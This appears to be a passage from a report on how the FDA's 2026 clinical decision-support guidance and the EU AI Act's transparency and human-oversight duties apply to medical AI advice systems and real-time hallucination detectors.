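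The 2022 guidance discussed time-critical decisions under the third condition, and the 2026 revision moved them to the fourth. Covington sees little practical change and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". An article in the National Law Review adds that the old restriction still appears in at least one passage on the third condition, possibly by mistake. Software that recommends an urgent spinal biopsy would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption under either reading.

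Interception could raise a further difficulty because, according to the same article, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is when judging whether independent review is possible. A gate that silently rewrites or blocks advice leaves the clinician less to review than one that attaches a warning to the original. A manufacturer that wants the exemption may therefore have to show what the gate changed and why.

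The scope of regulation differs by country. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial did not need an equivalent of the American permit to test an unapproved device.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a clear explanation one of the duties for high-risk systems, whereas in the FDA's test such an explanation can help keep software outside device regulation. As adopted, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers much of the software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists certain uses as high-risk in themselves, including triaging emergency patients.

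Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that hospitals and others who deploy them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Providers do not have to display a reasoning chain, though one could help a doctor interpret an answer.

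Article 14 requires human oversight by someone who can understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. This person should also remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals must give the job to people with the necessary training and authority. The "Confirm" button in the Taiwanese system lets a nurse reject a draft, but the nurse also needs enough time and information to spot the error.

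These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Existing EU law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

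### No standard for real-time detectors

Neither regime specifically requires a real-time hallucination detector. The FDA's four conditions concern the software's purpose and what the clinician can review, not whether another program has checked the answer. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but lets them choose the methods. A detector could be one of those methods, and the FDA could ask for evidence about it when reviewing a particular device.

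Neither the four conditions nor the Act sets a minimum sensitivity, a limit on false alarms or a maximum delay for such a detector. They also have no specific rule on whether unchecked advice should go through when the detector fails, and no test for whether a displayed reasoning chain is faithful. Hospitals that buy one of these systems will have to settle these points with the vendor and test the detector on their own records.
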